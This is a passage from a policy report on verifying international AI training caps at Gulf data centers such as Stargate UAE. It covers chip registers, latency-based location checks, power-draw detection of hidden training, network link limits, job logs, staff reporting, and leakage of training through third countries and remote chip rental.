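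Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to sample chips without visiting the campus. BIS would select chips at random, and their owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An agreement that included China would need a joint office instead. The method would show that the chips were probably still in the country, but not which building they came from.

### Checking location over a network

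Chips can also help to show where they are. In a location check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to a chip, which replies with a signature from its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Dubai within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometers away. A circle of that radius includes Abu Dhabi and part of the Iranian coast, but the nearest part of China is about 2,500 kilometers from Dubai. The check could therefore rule out smuggling to China, but it couldn't distinguish a declared hall in Abu Dhabi from a secret one elsewhere in the city. A server inside the campus could narrow the range a lot.

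IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged this method less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals also have trouble getting through data center walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes. Developers have demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The results can be coarse. In a test on another system, reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), reply times ruled out 9 of 11 false data center locations around the world but accepted the other two along with the true one.

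An operator can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away and gives inspectors a reason to visit. Copying the secret key is a more serious threat, because a small device in Abu Dhabi could then answer for a chip running somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences instead of a secret key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

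Chips packed in a crate can't respond to queries. US authorities have hidden trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers may help catch a smuggler, but they don't account for every delivery.

Nvidia is developing its own location check, based on reply times to Nvidia's servers. It would be optional for customers and appear first on Blackwell chips, the kind planned for Stargate UAE's first phase. Nvidia already has software called Fleet Intelligence for managing large groups of chips, but the company had not publicly confirmed that the technology to meet a legal tracking requirement exists, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

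Such a requirement may come soon. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location checks are one of about four mechanisms that would qualify, and on-site audits are another. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced.

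In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for that package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. His approval was the last one the three bills needed to be added, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 5, no final public text appears to confirm that the act is included. Even if it becomes law, it would do little to detect chips moving between two buildings in the UAE, because it targets diversion to "destinations of concern".

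### How ready the methods are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. The paper considers it sufficient, as of today, to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center and to control transfers and factories. So few companies make advanced chips and memory that governments could, in the worst case, halt production. Tracking would still work if an agreement covered ever smaller clusters, because inspectors follow each chip individually.

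Chip counting is weakest at finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. They think further research could identify many of the remaining owners but would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. This is less of a problem at Stargate UAE, where perhaps two thirds of the planned chips have yet to arrive and could be registered at the factory.

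Their verdict is about technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and national sovereignty, which may well decide whether the UAE accepts a register. They also don't score each method's readiness. Avellar and Grunewald do, for use in export enforcement:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
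| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that could be ready in about a year. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected a chip register and hand counts to be ready in less than a year, joint monitoring of doors in less than two years, and location checks in two to four years. Scher and Thiergart were preparing for governments willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and location checks are much harder to secure against such governments than against ordinary smugglers.

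CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, favors location checks backed by physical inspections. It rates them more robust than checking chips by video or having them mailed in, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. An AI agreement would need that too, since a chip's location is useful only if inspectors can compare it with a record of where the chip should be.

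A register with hand counts is probably the best choice for a first inventory in the Gulf, because hand counts need no new technology. Between visits, inspectors could then use location checks to decide where to go next.

### Objections to a shared register

Competitors could use a list of OpenAI's chips by site and date to work out how fast it was growing. To limit what inspectors learn, the operator could give them a digital fingerprint of each entry, which would prevent later changes without revealing the contents. It would then disclose only the entries the inspectors picked. A check of 300 chips would reveal 0.3 percent of the list, although the inspectors would still learn the total.

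Gulf governments would worry more about giving Iran a list of targets, especially of smaller or underground sites. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes chips that could prove they were in an allowed area without revealing where. That would work well for a ban on moving chips out of the UAE, but inspectors who had to count the chips in a particular hall would still need to know its location.

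The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The highest server estimate is about the price of 350 chips a year, at the rough figure of $36,000 per chip implied by Humain's loan.

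Trust in location checks is harder to secure. In 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). According to Transformer, location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and they don't expose the data a chip processes. Some critics fear that customers would still turn to Huawei. An agreement that included China could prevent this by applying the same rules to Huawei's chips, which an American law can't do by itself.

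The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, also tries to reassure customers about surveillance. It stresses that companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. International inspectors, however, would need to receive the data regularly, from servers that neither Nvidia nor any single government controlled.

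Even a perfect register would not show how the chips are used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

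## Checking what the chips are used for

Inspectors can verify an inventory by counting the chips, and Baker and colleagues point out that the same is true of a ceiling on chip ownership. To verify a training cap or a pause, inspectors would also have to find out whether the chips were being used to serve users or to train a model.

How closely inspectors have to look depends on the limit and on how long a run could last. At 30 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed, the first phase's chips could do about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 30-day month. To rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that month, inspectors would have to account for about three quarters of the chips' time, or 98 percent if the run could last a year. To rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a single month, they would have to account for 99.7 percent.

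### Power readings

When a model answers a question, its chips run the model forward to produce each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's internal numbers, and then adjusts them. Thousands of chips training one model calculate at the same time, exchange results and repeat the cycle about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Serving users doesn't produce this rhythm because their requests arrive irregularly.

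*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this beat even when it drifts. It needs one meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods, or about three a day for an honest operator.

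Monitoring for a whole day works better. The researchers tried eight ways of disguising training, and the most effective one escaped a day of monitoring in at most 13 percent of cases, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. With that much extra compute, Stargate UAE's first phase would need 15 to 28 days to match the result of an undisguised 10²⁶-operation run that takes eight days.

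All of this evidence comes from simulated power traces, and detection could be harder at a real campus. Other workloads with a regular cycle also set off the detector. The simulation assumes that the chips' power swings reach the meter intact, but Nvidia's GB300 racks, the kind planned for Stargate UAE, have energy storage in their power supplies to smooth out such swings for the grid. Inspectors might therefore have to put meters inside the racks, between the power supplies and the chips.

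Researchers have tested measurements at that level on real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. This method needs no extra equipment, but its results hold only if the hardware prevents an operator who controls the software from falsifying the readings.

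Both teams' software learned from labeled examples of training and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a monitor to recognize only the operator's declared work, so that anything else would raise an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference on one H200, with a median delay of three seconds. Scher and Thiergart had proposed a similar check, in which an inspector reads the operator's code while recording the chips' power use and afterwards needs only the power readings.

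| Measurement | Tested on | Main result | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meter for a site | Simulated data | At least 96% of runs caught, 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught over a day |
| Current probe, trained on examples | One H200, 1,610 recordings | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Chips' own readings | Nine chip types, 1,404 runs | 98.2% classified correctly, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% for the hardest cases |
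| Current probe, compared with declared work | One H200, 23.4 hours | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged |

At these error rates, each chip would raise a false alarm every 8.8 hours, so the first phase's 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising them together, which is what a large training run should produce.

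The comparison with declared work also depends on a baseline recorded from permitted work alone. When Kimpson added a little training to the recordings of permitted work, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. His test model was tiny by current standards, and a campus serving many large models would need many baselines. Inspectors would probably have to record a new one whenever OpenAI deployed a new model.

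Power draw is a better guide to the type of computation than to the amount, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage. A power reading alone rules out very little hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that even a perfect meter on Nvidia A100 chips could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format.

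Under the strictest extra conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. If the same percentage applied to Stargate UAE's first phase, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days, or 10²⁴ in about nine hours.

### Watching and limiting the network

Anyone who secretly trains a model in a data center has to move it out to use it elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors would receive digital fingerprints of the traffic and could check them against the operator's records. The device would make it harder to get results out, but it would not directly detect training inside. It also wouldn't catch a model that stayed in Abu Dhabi and was used there, or one that someone carried out on a disk.

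Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Serving text needs very little capacity. A group that sends out a million pieces of text a second, at 4 bytes each, uses 4 megabytes a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters produces roughly 200 gigabytes of adjustments at each step. Sending them over a 4-megabyte-a-second link would take 14 hours, while a whole step can take seconds over fast links.

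At Stargate UAE, a GB300 rack with its 72 closely linked chips would make a natural group. One rack working alone would need about 29 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but three and a half months to reach 10²⁴. Limits on the links between groups would therefore support a high compute cap very well but a low one rather poorly.

Inspectors could check the limits by examining cables and network equipment and installing cameras, without seeing any code. The limits would reduce the operator's flexibility. Scher and Thiergart warn that limits strict enough to block training might allow a site to serve text but not images or video, and that new training methods could make the limits less effective.

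### Logs and repeated work

An operator could log each job with its code, model, data, chips and running time. Digital fingerprints could protect the entries from later changes, as in a chip register. Inspectors would pick entries at random and repeat part of the work on a small cluster that all sides trusted. If 5 percent of the entries were false, 59 checks would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. Repeating a thousandth of the first phase's work would take about 100 chips.

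The repeated results have to match the originals, which is difficult because chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct computation may not match exactly when an auditor repeats it, and that small differences can accumulate over a training run. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern software gives identical results if the verifier knows the key settings.

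The inspectors will most easily know the settings if they have the same chips as the operator. This creates a small legal problem in the UAE, because an international inspectorate is not on the American list of approved recipients and would need a US license for its own hundred chips.

Inspectors can expose a false log entry by repeating the work, but this can't show that the log is complete. To check that, they would compare the logged work with the chips' total running time, a method that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The first phase's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logged jobs accounted for only 60 million, the remaining 12 million would be enough for about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator could also hide work by overstating how long its declared jobs took, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast those jobs should run.

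The chips themselves could also produce the records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes secure processors that issue receipts showing what data a chip processed and how. Software could combine millions of receipts into one statement, for instance that a cluster had trained no model above the cap, and inspectors would see only that statement.

Nvidia already offers some of the necessary features, such as encrypted processing that hides data from the machine's owner. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a determined government. They note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of security technology. Some flaws are permanent because they are in the hardware. Replacing the first phase's chips, at roughly $36,000 each, would cost $3.6 billion.

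### What staff could report

Large AI projects involve many people who could notice a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview these employees or let them report problems in confidence. To conceal who had reported something, the operator would regularly send all relevant employees to an office the inspectors controlled, for visits of equal length. Employees could read the operator's declarations there and point out anything that contradicted what they knew.

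This would fail if only a small, loyal group knew about the forbidden run. Baker and colleagues also expect there to be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more engineering work.

Witnesses to what happens at a Gulf campus would be in different countries. OpenAI's engineers could start a training run in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco, so the US government would have to allow interviews in the United States too. Technicians in the UAE would be more likely to know about moved chips, altered cables or a disconnected meter.

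Those technicians would need protection from the host state as well as from their employer. Most private-sector workers in the UAE are foreigners, and their residence permits usually depend on their jobs. After the wartime detentions over images of attacks, a technician could reasonably fear that the authorities would treat a report to foreign inspectors as spying.

The site protocol should therefore make such reports legal and let dismissed employees stay in the country or leave freely. The UAE can't credibly guarantee protection against itself, so another government would have to offer asylum in advance. Baker and colleagues list asylum and financial rewards as possible incentives for reporting. They would also limit what staff may disclose, so that staff can't use breach reports to pass on trade secrets.

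### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. A complete layer would let inspectors check that work was declared accurately and was permitted, that known sites did no undeclared work, and that no hidden sites existed.

| Layer | What it assumes | How soon it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Security functions in chips | Neither the owner nor the maker can secretly defeat them | Perhaps three to five years for new chips |
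| Network taps | The taps see enough traffic, and inspectors can interpret it | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Measurements reveal undeclared work, and inspectors have trusted computers | Sensors and methods of analysis still need development |
| Protected reporting by staff | Someone who knows of a breach is willing to report it | Almost immediately |
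| Interviews with staff | The people involved can't all lie convincingly | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages can reveal a breach | Already in use for other purposes |

The estimates in years are from Scher and Thiergart in 2024. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on those layers.

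The layers depend on different things so that one failure doesn't disable the rest. A flaw in an Nvidia chip would not affect a meter on its power cable, and anyone who tampered with the meter might need helpers, who could report it. If three layers each had an independent 70 percent chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it 97 percent of the time.

In Abu Dhabi, these checks would not be fully independent of each other. The UAE controls access to the site, the power supply, the telecom lines and the residence permits. If it expelled the inspectors, they could lose access to the sensors, the taps and the staff on the same day. Foreign intelligence agencies could continue monitoring, and the chips might keep sending receipts if the network stayed open. The 97 percent figure therefore applies to a cheating operator in a cooperative country. It would be much too high if the host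 state were helping the operator cheat.

### Physical access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, acknowledge that most of the methods they describe need years of research. They are still fairly optimistic because they think inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. The institute's later draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would likewise give inspectors continuing access to the chips from the start and rely more on functions built into the chips once those are ready.

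Other proposals also rely more on people than on new devices. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included re-running. If doubts remained after all the checks, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Access is a good substitute for research when inspectors can directly observe what they need to verify. Link limits are probably the best example, because inspectors can check cables, install meters and watch doors with existing equipment. But they can't see what a chip is computing by looking at it. To record a trustworthy baseline or repeat a job, they need the operator's code, and the UAE can't give them OpenAI's. Relying on access therefore replaces some of the research with negotiations, which would have to include the US government and the companies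 at an American-run campus.

As for switching off the chips, the UAE might accept it for a few racks under suspicion, but hardly for the whole campus.

### Building checks into a Gulf campus

Much of the Gulf's planned capacity hasn't been built yet, which is an advantage for verification. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. At a data center, similar visits could confirm that every power line passes a meter and every outside cable passes a tap. The builders could wire the racks in separate groups and set aside a secure room for the inspectors' computers.

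In the first phase of Stargate UAE, most of this would have to be retrofitted. One meter per rack would require about 1,400 devices, compared with 100,000 for a probe on every chip, though the readings would be less precise. The remaining 800 megawatts offer a better opportunity, as does Humain's site in Riyadh, which was still out to tender in October. Humain could add the meters and ducts to the building contract. This would make it much cheaper to admit inspectors later, without committing Saudi Arabia to doing so.

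Link limits, rack meters, sampled logs and staff interviews would be a reasonable starting set for verifying a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also need nearly complete logs.

### Whose consent inspectors would need

At Stargate UAE, the host state has to admit the inspectors, and the owner has to let them attach meters to its equipment. The operator has to share its logs and accept link limits, and customers have to let someone rerun samples of their work. A treaty signed by the host would not by itself override an American company's contract with a French customer, so the operator would need to put inspection terms into its leases and customer contracts before the chips went into service. A customer that refused to have its jobs logged could still rent racks with strict link limits, which inspectors can check without seeing any code.

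Even a power meter can reveal secrets about an AI model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover models' designs and parts of their contents. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector lost little accuracy when it took 1/256 as many readings per second. Inspectors could therefore agree to use slower probes, which should reveal less about the model.

Re-running is more intrusive because someone has to keep the customers' questions and data until the check is over. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing the data. But a foreign ministry that had bought one of G42's digital embassies would not want its files in an inspection archive. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days or storing only a random sample. Large customers could also keep their own records and produce them on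 request, and small ones could be exempt.

Baker and colleagues would also expect cloud companies and host governments to report violations, because both should notice them before international inspectors do. If the UAE failed to report a forbidden run, the other parties could take its silence as a sign of complicity. That inference would be fair only if the Emirati authorities could have noticed signs of the run, such as undeclared equipment or unexplained power use.

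### Reinforcement learning and training across several sites

Most of these checks rely on training looking different from inference, and reinforcement learning blurs that difference. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever worked. Making the attempts is inference, which can use most of the compute. If inference used 80 percent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would contain only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work that looked like training.

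*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable boundary for rules. The site-wide power detector is also less reliable for reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues built it for training in which all the chips work in sync, whereas reinforcement learning often uses one set of chips to make attempts and another to update the model at its own pace.

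The parties would first have to decide whether the attempts count toward the cap. If they do, inspectors need to know where the model's output goes. Answers for customers are sent out of the site, while attempts stay there and are used in the next update, so inspectors should look more closely at a site that generates huge amounts of text but sends out very little. This is only a clue, because AI agents also produce long working notes that customers never see. Logs and re-running should work better than power readings because they track the data from one job to the next.

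Scher and Thiergart worry that developers could split a large run across several sites with clusters of around 5,000 chips each, which would force inspectors to monitor fairly small data centers. Link limits would also slow such a run much less if it used DiLoCo, a training method Google DeepMind published in 2023 that needed about 500 times less communication between groups of chips. In the earlier example, a group would then exchange its 200 gigabytes once every 500 steps. If a step took ten seconds, the 14-hour transfer would slow training about elevenfold, instead of several thousandfold.

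If the UAE dispersed the first phase's chips over twelve sites, each site would need its own meters, taps and logs. To add up the computation in a run shared between sites, inspectors would have to match fingerprints of the same model across all twelve, and perhaps with sites in Texas. If the cap were as high as 10²⁶ FLOP, one site with about 8,300 chips would need three months to reach it, and all twelve together would need about eight days, so inspectors could detect a shared run before it finished by comparing the logs every few days. But a single site could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

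## Keeping a training cap or pause from leaking through third countries

Inspectors can check only the chips and companies that an agreement covers. If the United States and China capped training and the UAE stayed out, inspectors could account for every chip in Texas and Inner Mongolia while someone trained a model far above the cap in Abu Dhabi. Moving restricted activity to a place or user outside the agreement is called leakage, and it could happen in a Gulf state in four ways.

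*A party's own company trains abroad*, in a data center it runs. OpenAI could do this at Stargate UAE. A chip inventory would still be accurate, because the chips stay where they are listed, but a cap or pause would fail if it covered only training in the parties' own territory. Counting a company's training against its home state, wherever the computers are, would fix this.

*A party's company rents foreign chips.* This also defeats a cap or pause without changing an inventory of chips, but a foreign business operates the chips and may not know what its customer is doing. The customer's government can still forbid the training run, but it needs the cloud company's records to find out about it. The main control is therefore a duty on cloud companies to identify large customers and report what they rent.

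*Someone moves chips to an undeclared place.* An inventory fails as soon as the chips move, and a cap or pause fails once they start training. The controls are chip registers, inspections and location checks.

*The host could develop a frontier model itself*, meaning one close to the most capable in the world. It could do this without moving any chips or involving an American or Chinese company. A cap or pause agreed only between the United States and China would not bind an Emirati lab, so preventing this would require the host's consent or conditions set by its chip suppliers.

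### How quickly a Gulf site passes each threshold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose that training uses 40 percent of that speed. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, would then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (253,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 1,000,000 seconds

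The full gigawatt would take about a day and a half. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve both times, but it would not lower the count under the draft, which uses the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

Proposed limits on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include numerical limits. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²². They would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement, since many such models are already public and nobody can recall them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require a license from 10²⁵.

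| Total FLOP | Use as a threshold | First phase | Full gigawatt | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts (Scher and colleagues) | 100 seconds | 13 seconds | 3 |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of older models (Scher and colleagues) | 17 minutes | 2 minutes | 33 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 2.8 hours | 21 minutes | 325 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licensing (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 28 hours | 3.5 hours | 3,250 |
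| 10²⁶ | Threshold in American legislation | 12 days | 1.5 days | 32,500 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 116 days | 14 days | 325,000 |

The last column matters most for leakage. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP within three months, a developer would need a site about an eighth the size of Stargate UAE's first phase, and few countries outside the United States and China have that much capacity available. Two of the racks planned for Abu Dhabi would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

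Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ operations a second in *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's plan. The first phase would run at about 2.5 × 10²⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic. If those limits applied to a whole site, the first phase would exceed both even before it was used for training.

On December 4, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A cap at that level would have let a company train most of these models in any country, so it would have had no reason to move their training abroad to avoid the cap. This gives treaty designers a reason to prefer the lower thresholds. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the company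 has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, who mostly keep their figures secret.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He is right about the wording, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP might still have stopped the best models of 2026, but it would not stop models of that ability for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and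 the site needed to train it in three months would shrink from 32,500 H100-equivalents to about 3,600.

### A company's own data center abroad

American companies plan to operate in Abu Dhabi openly and with their government's approval, so this route would not be hidden. But it would be a serious loophole if a pause covered only large training runs inside the two powers' own borders. In a six-month pause, the full gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for more than a hundred training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

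American export law already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring. A treaty could likewise cover developers wherever they operate and require each one to report its training worldwide.

A company could respond by giving its code, or a half-trained model, to a Gulf partner it does not control. The partner would finish the run, and the company's own total would stay under the cap. To prevent this, the parties would have to control exports of models as well as chips. The United States created an export category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the AI Diffusion Rule but removed it in November 2026 without enforcing it, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

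### Chinese companies and rented chips

The best evidence that training moves abroad comes from Southeast Asia. American controls had made the best chips hard to get in China, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers, on chips leased from foreign operators (recounted in 황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*).

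Industry insiders told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that Chinese companies train models abroad, where the powerful chips are, and run them at home, where weaker chips are good enough (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, August 2026). Renting the chips was mostly legal at the time, because American export law dealt with goods that cross a border, and a customer in Beijing who sends a job to Malaysia moves no goods. It could still be illegal if the customer was on an American blacklist or hid behind a shell company.

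Caijing also reports the most specific accusation. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its AI on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that it opposed politicizing trade and technology. The accusation comes from a senior official, but he made it in a social media post, and it does not establish how much training took place in Thailand.

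Demand rose further when new restrictions seemed likely. Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington acted, according to three unnamed people cited in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Moonshot also reportedly looked at data centers in Europe, mainly to run models, but it asked about training clusters too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

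Critics of the July 2026 export rule warned that it allowed Chinese companies to train frontier models in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but nobody appears to have publicly shown that one has done so.

These companies were looking for better chips than they could buy at home, not evading a training cap, since none exists. A cap would give American developers a similar reason to look abroad, because their own chips would be under inspection.

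### The American rule on remote access

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has restricted remote access, the use of chips over a network from another country. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from getting around American chip controls through data centers in third countries. The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order.

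The rule requires a license from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The requirement also applies when the compute is for companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or for the foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. BIS decides each application individually, so this is not a complete ban. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

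"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has 15,824 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100-equivalents

That is a handful of racks, or 0.3 percent of Stargate UAE's first phase. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face export restrictions.

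The threshold is strict enough to enforce most proposed training caps, but too loose for the one by Scher and colleagues. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100-equivalents would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and just over a year to reach 10²⁵, but only about 39 days to reach 10²⁴. A customer could also rent 750 H100-equivalents at each of five unconnected data centers. If the customer could make all these chips work together efficiently, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 11 weeks without crossing the threshold at any data center.

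BIS also named five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips there, except to American companies, whose suppliers have to file reports. No Gulf state is on the list, but the limit on Chinese remote access applies everywhere. G42 and OpenAI can therefore buy chips for their own work in Abu Dhabi without a license, but they would need one to buy chips for a large cluster to rent to Alibaba.

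The rule puts pressure on host governments too. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may restrict imports from it, require licenses for more chips or downgrade its export status. The UAE could lose the status it gained in July.

An AI agreement could copy much of the American rule, including the duty to report a change of customers. But the rule targets Chinese companies and doesn't cover an American or Emirati company that rents the same racks. China would presumably insist on a version that covered every customer. The American rule may also change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about earlier Chinese rentals open to challenge.

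### What customer identity checks can and cannot do

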